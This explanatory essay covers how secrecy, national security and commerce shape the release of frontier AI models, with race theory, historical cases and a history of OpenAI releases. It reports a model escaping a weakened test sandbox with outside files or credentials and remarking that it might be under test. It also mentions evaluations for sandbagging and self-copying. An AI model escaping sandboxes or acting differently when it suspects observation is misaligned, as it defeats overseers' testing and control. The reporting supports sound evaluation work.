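# National security, secrecy and timing in the release of frontier AI models

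## What a release is, who tests it, and why states care

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best performance of its time. The company that trains one decides who may use it, when, and how much to publish about it, and governments increasingly take part in those decisions. Two launches in the autumn of 2026 show how much these decisions can differ. On October 29 the French company Mistral released Large 4, a model meant to help organisations find and repair security flaws in software. Anyone can download and run it, according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. Eleven days later the US company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 for much the same work, but only to organisations that pass its Cyber Verification Program. Each organisation's tier determines which security tasks it may run, according to The Tech Portal's *India's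 Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Anthropic can cut off a user's access to its model by closing their account, but Mistral cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Once the model is out, Mistral's vice president of science Pierre Stock said, "it's impossible to contain access". The two companies' models are not equally capable, though. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists five free-to-download Chinese models that scored above a preview of Large 4 on a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, so part of what Mistral released was already available elsewhere.

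### Forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the release methods used from 2018 to 2022 on a six-step scale from fully closed to fully open. Five arrangements matter most for the frontier models of 2026: internal deployment, trusted-partner access, paid access through an interface, open weights and staged release.

Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model it has not released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that build them. Solaiman notes that, at the extreme, only a select group within the developer knows that the model exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts drug companies, which must file trial protocols with the US regulator before and during testing, with AI developers, most of whose duties begin when they release a system externally.

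Trusted-partner access is release only to vetted organisations, chosen by the developer, the government or both. Anthropic picks the users of Mythos 5.2. The Trump administration approved the first customers, roughly 20, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The vetting can have gaps. Anthropic's business customers can use Mythos 5.2 inside a code-scanning product without having gone through the verification program, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

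With paid access through an interface, customers send requests to the developer's servers, where the model's parameters stay. The developer can log what users do, cap their usage and add safety classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests or answers. The same trained model can therefore be released in two forms at once. Mythos 5.2 and the widely available Fable 5.2 share the same underlying model, but Fable's classifiers block requests for penetration testing or exploit code, and the older Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable blocks. To understand what a company has released, one needs to know which safeguards came with the model.

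An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Users can adapt it freely and can weaken or remove its safety controls.

Staged release means making a model available in steps, by size, feature or group of users. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026 for selected cybersecurity partners and forbade them to share or resell their access. Paying customers were to follow, but Google gave no date. Mistral also staged Large 4, planning to let security experts and government authorities test a version with fewer restrictions before the public launch, according to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe's AI ambitions*. Staging delays wider access only if the weights don't leak. Stability AI staged the release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022,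 and the weights leaked 12 days after the first hosted release.

### What a developer discloses

Companies decide separately how widely to share a model and how much to disclose about it. Mistral's previous large model has public weights, but the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry records no information on the data used for its main training or later fine-tuning. Few people are allowed to use Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic published a good deal about what it can do.

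A developer or government may at first disclose only that something exists. On December 2, 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). A Reuters story in The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026), called the discoveries "unspecified". The public learned that the discoveries were real and that officials took them seriously, but not what they were.

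Developers may also make claims about a model's capabilities. Anthropic stated that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities on its own benchmark. Training details differ from such claims because they help others build the same thing. Solaiman observes that developers may withhold training code and configuration settings for reasons of competition, intellectual property or misuse, and an outsider who sees only the omission cannot tell which reason applied. By contrast, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, with a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

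Known dangers come last. Developers usually describe them in a system card, their own published report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). The model could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping. It used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the new model remarked more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

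### Who tests a model, and what each form of access shows

The developer tests a model first, with complete access and a stake in the result. Government institutes and private evaluators may also test it before release, if the developer consents. The main government institutes are the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing unit. Private evaluators include METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design all tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before release. Two months earlier, UK AISI had reportedly not received pre-release access to an Anthropic model for the first time, as Kelly (2026) described in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

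What testers can learn depends on which version of a model the developer gives them, and the filtered version that customers get is the least informative. On one of the cyber tests that Tom's Hardware lists, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, while the preview of Mistral Large 4 scored 82%. Artificial Analysis marked both American models as having declined some tasks, and Astra had the highest score in the table on another test in the same set. Its 0% therefore very probably reflects refusals rather than a lack of skill. With safeguards disabled, Opus 5.5 found 81.3% of the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own benchmark. The tests differ, so the two Opus scores aren't directly comparable, but the filtered score is clearly not an upper limit on what the model can do.

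Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort tester access into three depths. With black-box access, the evaluator sends requests and reads the answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this typical of most current outside evaluations. The model tested can be one with its classifiers switched off, or a "helpful-only" version never trained to refuse. Black-box access can also include the raw reasoning text that the model produces before answering, which helps an evaluator tell a model that cannot do a task from one that declines it or underperforms.

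Grey-box access also lets evaluators see some of the model's internals and train it further on their own data. Suppose a model completes a certain attack once in a thousand attempts on average. An evaluator who tries a hundred times has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of seeing no success, and may well report that the capability is absent. An evaluator who can read the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text can estimate rare behaviour more directly instead of waiting for it to appear. Further training can also bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal, which is especially relevant to open-weight models because any user can train them further.

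White-box access lets evaluators see a model's internal activations and gradients (the signals training uses to adjust the model's parameters). They can then intervene inside the model or look for internal patterns associated with lying, and they have found dangerous behaviour this way that questioning alone missed.

Information and time, as well as depth of access, affect how well evaluators can test a model. An evaluator who knows what dangerous material the training data contained can aim the tests better, and one with more time can repair a failed test and run it again. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of two Anthropic models in 2025 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues propose matching access to the stakes: black-box access with minimal information for a minor update, grey-box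 access for a significant jump in capability, and white-box access with comprehensive information when the decision to deploy depends on the result.

The public gets access last, and what it sees depends on the form of release. Users of a paid interface get the filtered product, often with a limit on how many requests they can send. Users of an open-weight model get the parameters themselves, but by the time they have them, any harm may already be under way. Independent tests of open models are still useful. Kimi K3, for example, came close to Western frontier models on popular benchmarks, but a British institute found that its cyber capabilities were far behind.

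Giving testers deeper access to a model creates security risks. Someone who can read a model's output probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design, and white-box access could let a tester reconstruct some of the parameters. Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain most of this risk by keeping the parameters on their own servers or by having evaluators work on site.

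### Reasons for holding back

States care because a frontier model may have an ability they want to keep to themselves, or at least to have first. The simplest security reason for restricting a release is to deny a capability to adversaries, which works only while nobody else offers the same capability. The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, US officials wanted early access to new models to find threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before wide deployment.

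A government may also want its companies to keep their lead, whether or not a given capability is dangerous. A State Department representative, asked whether the new restrictions undercut American efforts to build an AI coalition, replied that technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". Protecting that lead may justify more secrecy about training details than about the product, since the details would help a rival laboratory far more than they would help a criminal.

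Theft is a related worry, because whoever steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. Outsiders can also copy a model's abilities without a break-in through distillation, which means training another model on a large number of its answers. They cannot do this if nobody outside the developer can query the model.

Other restrictions are meant to give defenders time. If a model finds flaws that attackers will soon be able to find with their own models, it makes sense to give the people who maintain the software access first. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. Google made a similar argument for Argon and said early testing had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*.

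Finally, a government may want to use the capability itself. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector security teams for defensive work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). A state that used a withheld model to break into foreign networks would be unlikely to announce it, so public silence is weak evidence about whether offensive use occurs.

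### Reasons for revealing

Secrecy also has drawbacks for a state, because a capability deters only those who know about it. But if the state displays the capability, rivals also learn what to build.

Openness can win foreign users. In *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), published alongside two open-weight models, OpenAI described AI models as "a form of soft power" and hoped that open weights would draw "swing states" towards American technology. According to Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026), Meta presented its open-weight Muse Spark Open as a rival to Chinese models in October 2026, days after announcing new closed models.

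Allies want some assurance that they will not be shut out. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partner programme for its Mythos models, at first had no Indian members. The Indian industry association Nasscom reportedly objected that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide, and in June 2026 Anthropic extended access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including India. Mistral uses the same worry to sell its models, because nobody can cut off a customer who already has the weights.

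### Telling security from commerce

Nearly all of these actions also have an ordinary business explanation. Secrecy about training protects an investment, and limiting a model to a few customers at first can save scarce computing capacity. A warning that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises how good it is, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has dismissed his American competitors' talk of existential danger as self-serving. Open weights attract developers to a company that trails the leaders. By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons to look powerful and responsible.

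The same mechanism can serve both safety and commercial interests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 passes certain requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, to a weaker model. Rerouting biology questions looks like a safety measure, while blocking distillation looks like a way to protect the product. But in the Russian-language report *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that distillation is no serious commercial threat to the company and that he worries more about copies that inherit dangerous abilities without the safeguards. He may be right, but one would expect him to say this whether or not it was true.

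Internal documents would be better evidence, especially those written before the public explanation, but few ever become public. Minutes that discuss attacks on hospitals would support a security motive, while a discussion of a rival's launch date would suggest a competitive one.

The costs a company bears are easier to observe. By Amodei's account, Anthropic had planned to release Mythos widely in February 2026 but waited four months to build protections. Four months of lost sales would be a real sacrifice, though a smaller one if Anthropic lacked the capacity to serve those customers anyway, and the figure is the company's own. OpenAI's conduct in June is somewhat stronger evidence of a sacrifice. It limited the release of GPT-5.6 but openly objected to the arrangement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". A company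 that wanted the restriction for its own reasons would have had little cause to complain.

The most useful test of a government's actions is whether they treat rival developers equally. A rule based on a dangerous capability should apply to every model that has it, whoever made the model. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of Fable 5 and said he found no risks that other public models did not share. If he is right, the order against Anthropic fails this test, and capability alone cannot explain it. The explanation would have to include something else, such as politics, haste or information that officials have not published. Checking his claim requires measuring the competing models under the same conditions, with their classifiers off, and only the developers can grant that access for models whose weights they have not released.

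## When concealing a capability pays: theory and earlier cases

Whether hiding a capability is worthwhile depends on what rivals would do if they knew about it. They might give up, race harder, copy the method or repair the weakness it exploits. Formal models of technology races cover whether this knowledge makes rivals give up or speed up, while studies of military secrecy cover how easily rivals can respond to what they learn.

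### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

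A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival builds a working AI, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, but when μ is small, a team can easily overtake the others by cutting precautions.

The model assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds a risk of ε to the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff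 by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level, or full safety if it exceeds 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risk. The strongest team still wins, so the risk is high only when every team is weak.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap between the top two teams, Δ, matters. The leader sets its safety level at Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. The second team could still win by cutting its precautions further, but its AI would then be so likely to fail that it would gain nothing over letting the leader win.

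With two teams (n = 2), maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, safety under no information is 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so there is no risk. With private information, the chance of disaster is (en − e + 1)^n / ((n + 1)μ^n) = 4/12, or 33%. With public information, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)^(n + 1) / (e(n + 1)μ^n) = 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or about 42%.

At these settings, public information about capabilities does more harm in close races than good in lopsided ones. If the two capabilities are 1.5 and 1.4 and both teams know it, the leader takes almost no precautions (s = 0.1) and the chance of disaster is 90%. If the leader knew only its own capability, it would choose s = 0.75, for a risk of 25%. Public information helps when the gap is wide. With capabilities of 1.9 and 0.4, the leader can choose complete safety, whereas under private information it would accept a 5% risk.

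The summary of *Racing to the Precipice* states that the danger grows the more teams know, but the model doesn't always bear this out. With less enmity and a smaller role for skill, public information is safer than private, as the same formulas show for two teams:

| What each team knows | Risk at e = 1, μ = 2 | Risk at e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 78% |
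| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the exception in their discussion. They suggest encouraging teams to share information when enmity and μ are both low and to keep it private when either is high, but add that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

### What luck changes

In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager dropped that assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their version two states compete, and the first wins with probability exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), where k₁ and k₂ are their scores and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0 each state has an equal chance of winning. As m increases, the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

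Decisiveness determines whether public or private information is more dangerous. In simulations with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information was riskier than private information when decisiveness (m) was above 6, and less risky when it was below 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning. When luck matters more, close rivals gain less by cutting precautions, so states that know they are close quickly become more careful. Under private information, states that know they are weak keep taking risks, and they sometimes win by luck.

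Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field and high when a technology improves on an existing one. They concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and nobody can infer it from the current competition in AI. A laboratory that publishes its results may therefore calm its rivals or alarm them, and we cannot predict which from the theoretical models alone.

Both models also take what each side knows as given, whereas real states choose what to reveal and can lie. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible disclosure might have prevented this race. They also treat South Africa's hidden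 nuclear programme as a case where secrecy kept a close competition from becoming a race, but this example is less convincing because South Africa was never close to matching the superpowers.

### Capabilities that disclosure can destroy

Some capabilities work only while the adversary doesn't know about them. A tank remains useful after the adversary learns of it, but an attack through a software flaw may fail as soon as the adversary patches the flaw. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) examines when states still disclose such capabilities in peacetime. Long explained the argument in International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). A state has most reason to hide a capability if it has no other way to do the same job and the adversary could counter it quickly, and least reason if it has a substitute and the adversary would need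 years to counter it.

*Invisible Doomsday Machines*, an earlier essay (Green and Long, 2017), gives one example of concealment and one of disclosure. In the early 1980s the United States allegedly developed a programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so the United States kept the programme secret. But after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications. It had other sources of intelligence, changing the Soviet system would have been expensive, and disclosure exposed a Soviet lie.

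Whether it pays to conceal a capability can change over time. In the 1960s the United States hid its ability to track Soviet missile submarines, until a spy ring led by John Walker revealed it. The Soviets responded with longer-range missiles, which let their submarines stay near home. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of its advantage and talked about it openly. Officials believed the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines, and hoped to persuade Moscow that it could not win that competition. Long argued that disclosure is less useful in a crisis, because an adversary can back down, repair its weaknesses and return to the dispute two years later.

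A state can also reveal what it can do without revealing how. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, criticised Green and Long for blurring this distinction. A navy might show that it can hit ships at a certain distance while keeping the missile's technical details secret. Similarly, a software flaw found by an AI model loses its value to an attacker once someone repairs it, but the model can still find others. Its owner can therefore advertise the model's general skill at finding flaws and keep the flaws themselves secret, as happened with the cryptographic discoveries announced in December 2026. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues note that even a proof of concept can intensify a race.

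### Why inspection can be dangerous

If secrecy intensifies a race, rivals could agree to limits and inspect each other. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why they seldom do. In their model, one state monitors another that might secretly arm. Inspections must make detection likely enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the agreement. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe.

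This result arises because inspectors would also learn other secrets kept in the same place. If they learned only whether the other side was complying, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, so mistrust alone doesn't explain the result. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which states could count through ordinary espionage.

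Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to need to be more intrusive when a capability is small, quick to deploy or similar to civilian technology, and they give cyber weapons as an example. Frontier models pose the same difficulty, because thorough testing requires deep access, which can expose a model's design. Charnock and colleagues propose testing on the developer's own servers, which would reduce the exposure, but a foreign government would then have to trust that it was testing the right model.

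### Which information to publish

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) wrote that openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good in the long run, but that openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could make the race to develop AI closer. The race could become so close that no team could win while using a safety method that caused delay or limited performance. He also thought more openness would be mostly beneficial in the short term, so his analysis doesn't support secrecy in general.

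In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether publication helps those who want to misuse a result more than those who want to prevent misuse. Their answer depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, and how easily defenders can find and spread a remedy. Computer-security researchers often favour disclosing software flaws because vendors can issue a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming that this holds for AI research, since some misuse, such as automated deception, exploits weaknesses in people or institutions that a patch can't fix. For models that find software flaws, though, the speed of patching matters a great deal.

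### Fission research, 1939–42

The physicist Leo Szilard feared that Nazi Germany would use published work on nuclear fission to build a bomb. In 1939 he asked colleagues to hold back their results, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. Voluntary secrecy began to work in the United States the following year. According to a history by Arvin Quist, cited in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), Szilard withheld a paper in February 1940 and was perhaps the first to do so.

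Probably the most important result that the scientists withheld was a measurement showing that graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently had they seen the American figure. That is possible, but any competent laboratory could have repeated the measurement, so the secret held only because the Germans made a mistake.

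Emery-Xu and colleagues use fission to illustrate decisiveness. American, German and Soviet scientists kept publishing important results, some as late as 1942, and secrecy grew as a bomb began to look achievable. Szilard doesn't fit this account very well, because he was already arguing for secrecy in 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb still ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Fear of who might win seems to explain his behaviour better than confidence that the race was nearly over.

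In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that fission papers had disappeared from American journals. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. An AI developer that suddenly stops publishing on a subject similarly risks revealing that it is working on that subject in secret.

### Public-key cryptography

GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret for more than two decades. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. In 1970 GCHQ employee James Ellis showed that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another way to agree on a key soon afterwards.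 GCHQ made the work public in 1997.

By then the secret had long lost its value. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and in 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised a system very close to Cocks's. Secrecy gave GCHQ a lead of a few years, but it also kept a useful defensive tool from the public during that time and denied the British inventors credit.

Green and Long's two considerations explain little here, because an adversary who learned of public-key cryptography would have had no weakness to repair. The danger for an intelligence agency was that its targets would adopt the method and make their communications harder to read. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), a reply to Green and Long, addresses this problem of diffusion.

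American officials worried about the spread of academic cryptography too. In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an employee of the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, wrote to a professional society of engineers that publishing such research might violate arms-export rules. He wrote as a private citizen, and the NSA denied prompting the letter. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and lifted it after protests. The NSA then sought an agreement with researchers. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency for review before publication. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented. The central ideas were already in print by then, so review could at most slow the work that built on them.

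### What the US government can classify

The NSA had to ask because American law gives the government little power over research that it neither owns nor pays for. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A company's discovery doesn't become classified merely because it is dangerous. The Invention Secrecy Act, which the government used against Davida, applies to private work, but only if it appears in a patent application.

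Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design no matter who produces it, so a private physicist's idea can be secret as soon as the physicist thinks of it. In 1979 the government used the Act to obtain a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, and no appeals court ruled on whether such secrecy is constitutional.

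Mark and Scher, who favour classifying dangerous AI research, treat the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. They expect the First Amendment to be a serious obstacle. An order not to publish research would be a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume such orders unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher also think Congress would have to pass a new law first. The analogy also has a practical weakness. The government already controlled most nuclear weapons research when Congress passed the Act, whereas private companies now do most frontier AI research and sell products based on it.

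Cryptography is the closer parallel. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional where they required researchers to get permission before disclosing privately developed cryptographic ideas. Daniel Bernstein later sued over the same rules, which required a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. In 1996 a district court agreed that the requirement was a prior restraint. The appeals court distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court and, as Mark and Scher note, it set no binding precedent.

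On one reading, the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If that reading is right, the government could more easily stop a company from releasing a model than stop its researchers from explaining how they built it. Such limits on the government don't prevent a company from staying silent when officials ask it to.

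## 2019–2024: staged release, undisclosed training details and the first government testing

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a San Francisco non-profit with no product to sell, decided to withhold GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user typed in. No official had asked it to do so. By the end of 2024 OpenAI was withholding much more, and two governments were testing its models before launch.

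### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it held back the full model because of concerns about malicious uses, including fake news articles, impersonation, and the automatic production of spam and abusive posts. OpenAI's charter of April 2018 had already predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

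OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters in February 2019, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.56 billion, in November. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI at first withheld the full model and turned to what it called a "staged release" only in May.

Between release stages, OpenAI and four research groups studied what GPT-2 could do. Researchers at Cornell University asked people whether they believed its news articles. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that 72% of one group of readers judged the articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had chosen which samples the readers saw, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. In the Cornell researchers' comparison of model sizes, available by November, the full model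 scored 6.91 on a ten-point credibility scale and the 774-million-parameter version scored 6.72. OpenAI gave this small difference as one reason for releasing the full model. Terrorism specialists at the Middlebury Institute found that, with further training, GPT-2 could write propaganda for several extremist ideologies.

OpenAI also worried that machine-written text would be hard to detect. The best automatic detectors had accuracies in the low to mid-90s per cent, and OpenAI estimated that a usable one would need at least 99.9%. A detector needs such high accuracy because most text is written by people. Suppose a machine wrote 100 out of 10,000 articles, and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would catch 95 of the machine-written articles but also flag 495 human-written ones, so about five in six of the flagged articles would be false positives.

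Many machine-learning researchers objected to the staged release of GPT-2. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing its work. Others said that the method was well known and that any competent group with money could repeat it. They were largely right. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. The same month two recent graduates of Brown University published a full-size copy, which they said took about $50,000 of computing.

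OpenAI's delay therefore kept the model from people without much skill or money, but did little to keep it from a well-funded propaganda agency. In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have worked, the danger may never have been great, or misuse may have gone unnoticed because the detectors were so poor.

OpenAI had chosen its own outside testers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by Stanford researchers, warned that testers chosen by a developer may be seen as risking their early access if they share unflattering results. It proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access.

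### GPT-3, GPT-4 and the missing recipe

OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and accepted a $1 billion investment from Microsoft that July. Its next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI never released them. In June 2020 it invited selected customers to use the model through a paid interface. It gave three reasons: sales would pay for research, few outsiders could run so large a model, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it. In September it licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, which gained access to the underlying model.

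The GPT-3 paper still described the model's design, mix of training data and amount of computation, which helped others build similar models. In April 2021 Huawei and its Chinese partners described PanGu-α, a Chinese-language model with up to 200 billion parameters. In May 2022 Meta offered researchers OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model built to match GPT-3. Large companies, including Huawei, which is central to China's technology policy, thus needed a year or two to catch up with GPT-3 without access to its parameters.

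With GPT-4, OpenAI also withheld details of how it built the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, amount of computation, training method and how OpenAI assembled the data, and cites "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as reasons. Outsiders had to guess at the missing details, and *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) speculated that GPT-4 was a "mixture of experts", a model with many specialised parts, only a few of which work on any given piece of text.

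Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge the day after GPT-4's launch in 2023 that competition was the more important reason for withholding training details at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. The safety argument was older than GPT-4. In January 2016 he had written to his co-founders that it would make sense to become less open as powerful AI came closer, and that sharing everything was useful in the meantime for recruiting staff. Nothing on the public record suggests that the US government asked OpenAI to withhold the details.

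OpenAI also waited before launching GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and announced on March 14, 2023. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), six months of safety work, which included an extra training reward for safe behaviour, made GPT-4's answers to malicious requests safer. More than 50 outside experts also looked for dangerous behaviour. They included the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The center tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources, but it could not train them further and did not test the final version.

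GPT-4's system card gives another reason for taking time before a release, because a launch could speed up the race between developers and lower safety standards. OpenAI asked expert forecasters how to reduce this risk, and they predicted that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly than GPT-3 would both help. OpenAI launched in March 2023 anyway. It also studied GPT-4's effect on international stability, which it expected to come mainly from increased demand for competing products in other countries.

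The public had been using GPT-4 for five weeks by then. Microsoft built its Bing chatbot on the model in February without naming it, and the company and OpenAI confirmed this only afterwards, as *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* notes. People who reported Bing's strange and sometimes hostile replies could not know they were describing OpenAI's newest model.

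### o1's hidden reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the older GPT-4o. Users saw the answer and a model-written summary of the reasoning, but not the reasoning itself.

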